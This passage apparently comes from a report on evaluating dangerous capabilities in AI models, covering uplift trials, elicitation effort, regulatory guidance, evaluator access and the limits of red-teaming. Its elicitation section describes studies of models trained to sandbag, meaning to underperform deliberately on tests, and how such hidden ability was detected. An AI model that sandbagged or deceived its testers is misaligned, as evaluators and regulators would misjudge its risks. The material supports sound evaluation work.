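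*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes measuring uplift instead, meaning how much a model adds to what people can do with ordinary tools. Its measure is

U = performance of people with the AI / performance of people without it.

The proposed experiment compares participants using search engines and other normal resources, participants who also have the AI, and the AI alone. Testing the AI alone shows whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answers. If people alone completed 10% of tasks, the AI alone 40% and people with the AI 50%, U would be 5. But people with the AI would complete only 1.25 times as many tasks as the AI alone, so most of the gain would have come from the model.

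The ratio is easy to understand but leaves out how often people succeed without the AI. U is 5 whether success rises from 1% to 5% or from 10% to 50%. If nobody succeeds without the AI, U becomes infinite, however few succeed with it. The paper treats an infinite value as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attack possible, but in a small trial that value could easily arise by chance. If 5% of people could succeed unaided, a group of 20 would contain no successes 36% of the time.

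These trials also need to be large enough to detect a dangerous effect. The paper recommends a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, for example U = 5. By a standard approximation, this takes about 28 people per group if the success rate rises from 10% to 50%, but about 220 per group if it rises from 2% to 10%. Difficult tasks, which are often the ones evaluators worry about most, therefore need the largest trials. Because a small trial can miss a large effect, the paper recommends that when a trial finds no significant difference, evaluators test whether the effect falls below a limit set in advance.

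Researchers can't ethically run the most direct test, which would be to ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to use a safe substitute task and show that performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks. The trials also take months, during which developers may release new models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using past trials to work out the relationship and new trials as spot checks. This would need a good collection of past trials, but the paper's review found that existing ones had too few participants, lacked control groups or used inconsistent methods.

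Red-team reports rarely compare people using the model with people using ordinary tools, so they can't show how well harmful text predicts real help. A model could produce alarming text that a user could also have found with a search engine. It could also help a lot without writing anything a judge would flag, for example by finding the mistake in a failed experiment.

### How much elicitation is enough?

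To measure a model's hidden ability, a developer has to decide how hard to look for it. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better prompting, tools and similar methods improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A test that leaves out these methods could badly underestimate what a model can do.

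Some abilities may appear only after further training. Researchers have trained models to *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below their ability on a test, to compare ways of detecting it. In *The Elicitation Game*, prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored full performance, while prompting was unreliable.

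The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging. A higher score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging, though it does show what performance someone with the weights could get from it. Because the researchers built the sandbagging models for these experiments, the results may not apply to a model that learned to underperform during ordinary training.

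Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that testers do as much elicitation as a motivated attacker would. They also consider a more cautious rule, that testers put in more effort than any likely attacker, after adjusting for the quality of the work. They think this would probably be too cautious and a poor use of resources, but they acknowledge that how much effort is appropriate "remains an open question".

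This uncertainty weakens any claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could argue that an AI system is safe, recommends a large margin between the abilities that tests bring out and those that would be dangerous. Its example is GPT-2, a weak early model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Even for such a model, the paper considers it difficult to rule out that tools built around it later could make it dangerous. A model that falls just short of a danger threshold under today's methods gives much less reassurance than GPT-2.

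### What official guidance asks evaluators to do

The AI Security Institute has turned elicitation into a checklist for its own teams. In outline, an evaluator who follows it would:

1. Set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot.
2. Keep the data used for improving prompts separate from the data used for the final test.
3. Write good prompts and build the software that lets the model work in steps or use tools.
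4. Look for gross failures, such as a model misusing its tools, and fix them.
5. Keep trying prompting techniques until none of the remaining ones seems likely to help.
6. Record failed experiments as well as successful ones, in a common format.

The institute also considers which attackers could use each method, given their technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power. A lone beginner might be able to write a better prompt, but running several copies of a model that criticise each other's work takes more of all three.

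To keep the data separate, the International Network's document suggests, as a starting point, exploring with two to five questions, using 70–80% of the questions to improve the prompts, and reserving 20–30% for the final score. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with every prompt, the best prompt will score about 63% on average through luck alone. Testing that prompt on new questions would remove this bias, but with only 50 of them the result would still be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

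Zhu and colleagues chose the best of ten prompting strategies for each jailbreak and reported its score on the same questions they used to choose it. This may make jailbroken models look slightly more capable than they are.

The network also asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and why, and to describe any jailbreaks they used. It recommends checking automated judges against human ratings. It also recommends reading transcripts for subtle refusals, because it knows of no robust way to prevent unintended ones. Following this advice would prevent several of the errors described above. But the document covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out red-teaming, propensity tests and human uplift studies, the methods evaluators would most need for comparing how easily people can misuse a base model and its tuned version.

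The American guidance has a similar gap. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The voluntary guidelines cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST expects to publish guidelines on other kinds of evaluation later.

The European Union asks for more in the safety and security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the chapter's duties on elicitation. Companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art methods and minimise the risk that a test underestimates the model or that the model deceives the testers. Their methods must match both the capabilities of likely attackers and the model's expected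 use. Examples of suitable methods include fine-tuning, tools and extra computing time for each answer. For a model with open weights, matching likely attackers would presumably mean testing the model after training away its refusals.

Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

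It is easier for a company to promise that its tests will match what attackers can do than to show that they did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy 75% on this point. The policy tied elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers and listed methods such as fine-tuning. It lost marks because it did not state what resources the company assumed attackers had, or how much computing power the company would use for fine-tuning.

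### Access for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can follow this guidance only with enough access to the model. The EU code requires "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
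|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the output | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as token probabilities | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full access, including internal activations and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | Very large jumps, or when the release depends on the result |

They interpret these levels as corresponding to three standards named in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They expect the standards to change over time.

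The level of access doesn't determine which version of the model an evaluator tests. A company could let outsiders prompt a helpful-only model with its filters off, which would help them tell refusal from inability without giving them the weights. But outsiders would need to fine-tune the model to estimate what an attacker could add through training. For a base model, token probabilities would let a tester measure how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear in a sample.

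A red-team result also depends on how much time evaluators had. Two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can fix faulty tests and repeat surprising results, which can reduce both false alarms and missed dangers.

Companies have reason to limit access, because an evaluator could leak trade secrets or details of the safeguards, and a dishonest one could misuse a helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with temporary accounts, records of what evaluators do and secure connections to the model. Those measures take staff time, and some of the more advanced privacy tools are not yet efficient enough for large models.

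### Why red-teaming can't carry a safety claim alone

Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming can help a company find and fix problems, but they think treating it as an answer to every safety concern comes close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. The exercises they reviewed had different goals, testers and resources, and there was no standard for reporting the results. Organisations published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases.

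Failed attacks are better evidence for a narrow claim than for a broad one. A company might report that 40 experienced testers, each with two hours and access to the released system, made 3,000 attempts, and that specialists who reviewed the model's answers found none useful. If the attempts were independent, this would suggest that similar attacks succeed at most about 0.1% of the time. To argue that the release as a whole is safe, the company would also need evidence about what the model can do without refusals, how well the company protects the weights, and how quickly it would notice a new jailbreak.

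Feffer and colleagues list questions for planning and reporting red-team exercises. The first questions cover which version of the model the team will test, including any fine-tuning, and which safeguards are already in place. Later ones cover whether the testers' resources realistically match an attacker's and what the team might have missed because of who was on it. A team comparing base and tuned models should also report how much experience its testers had with each kind.
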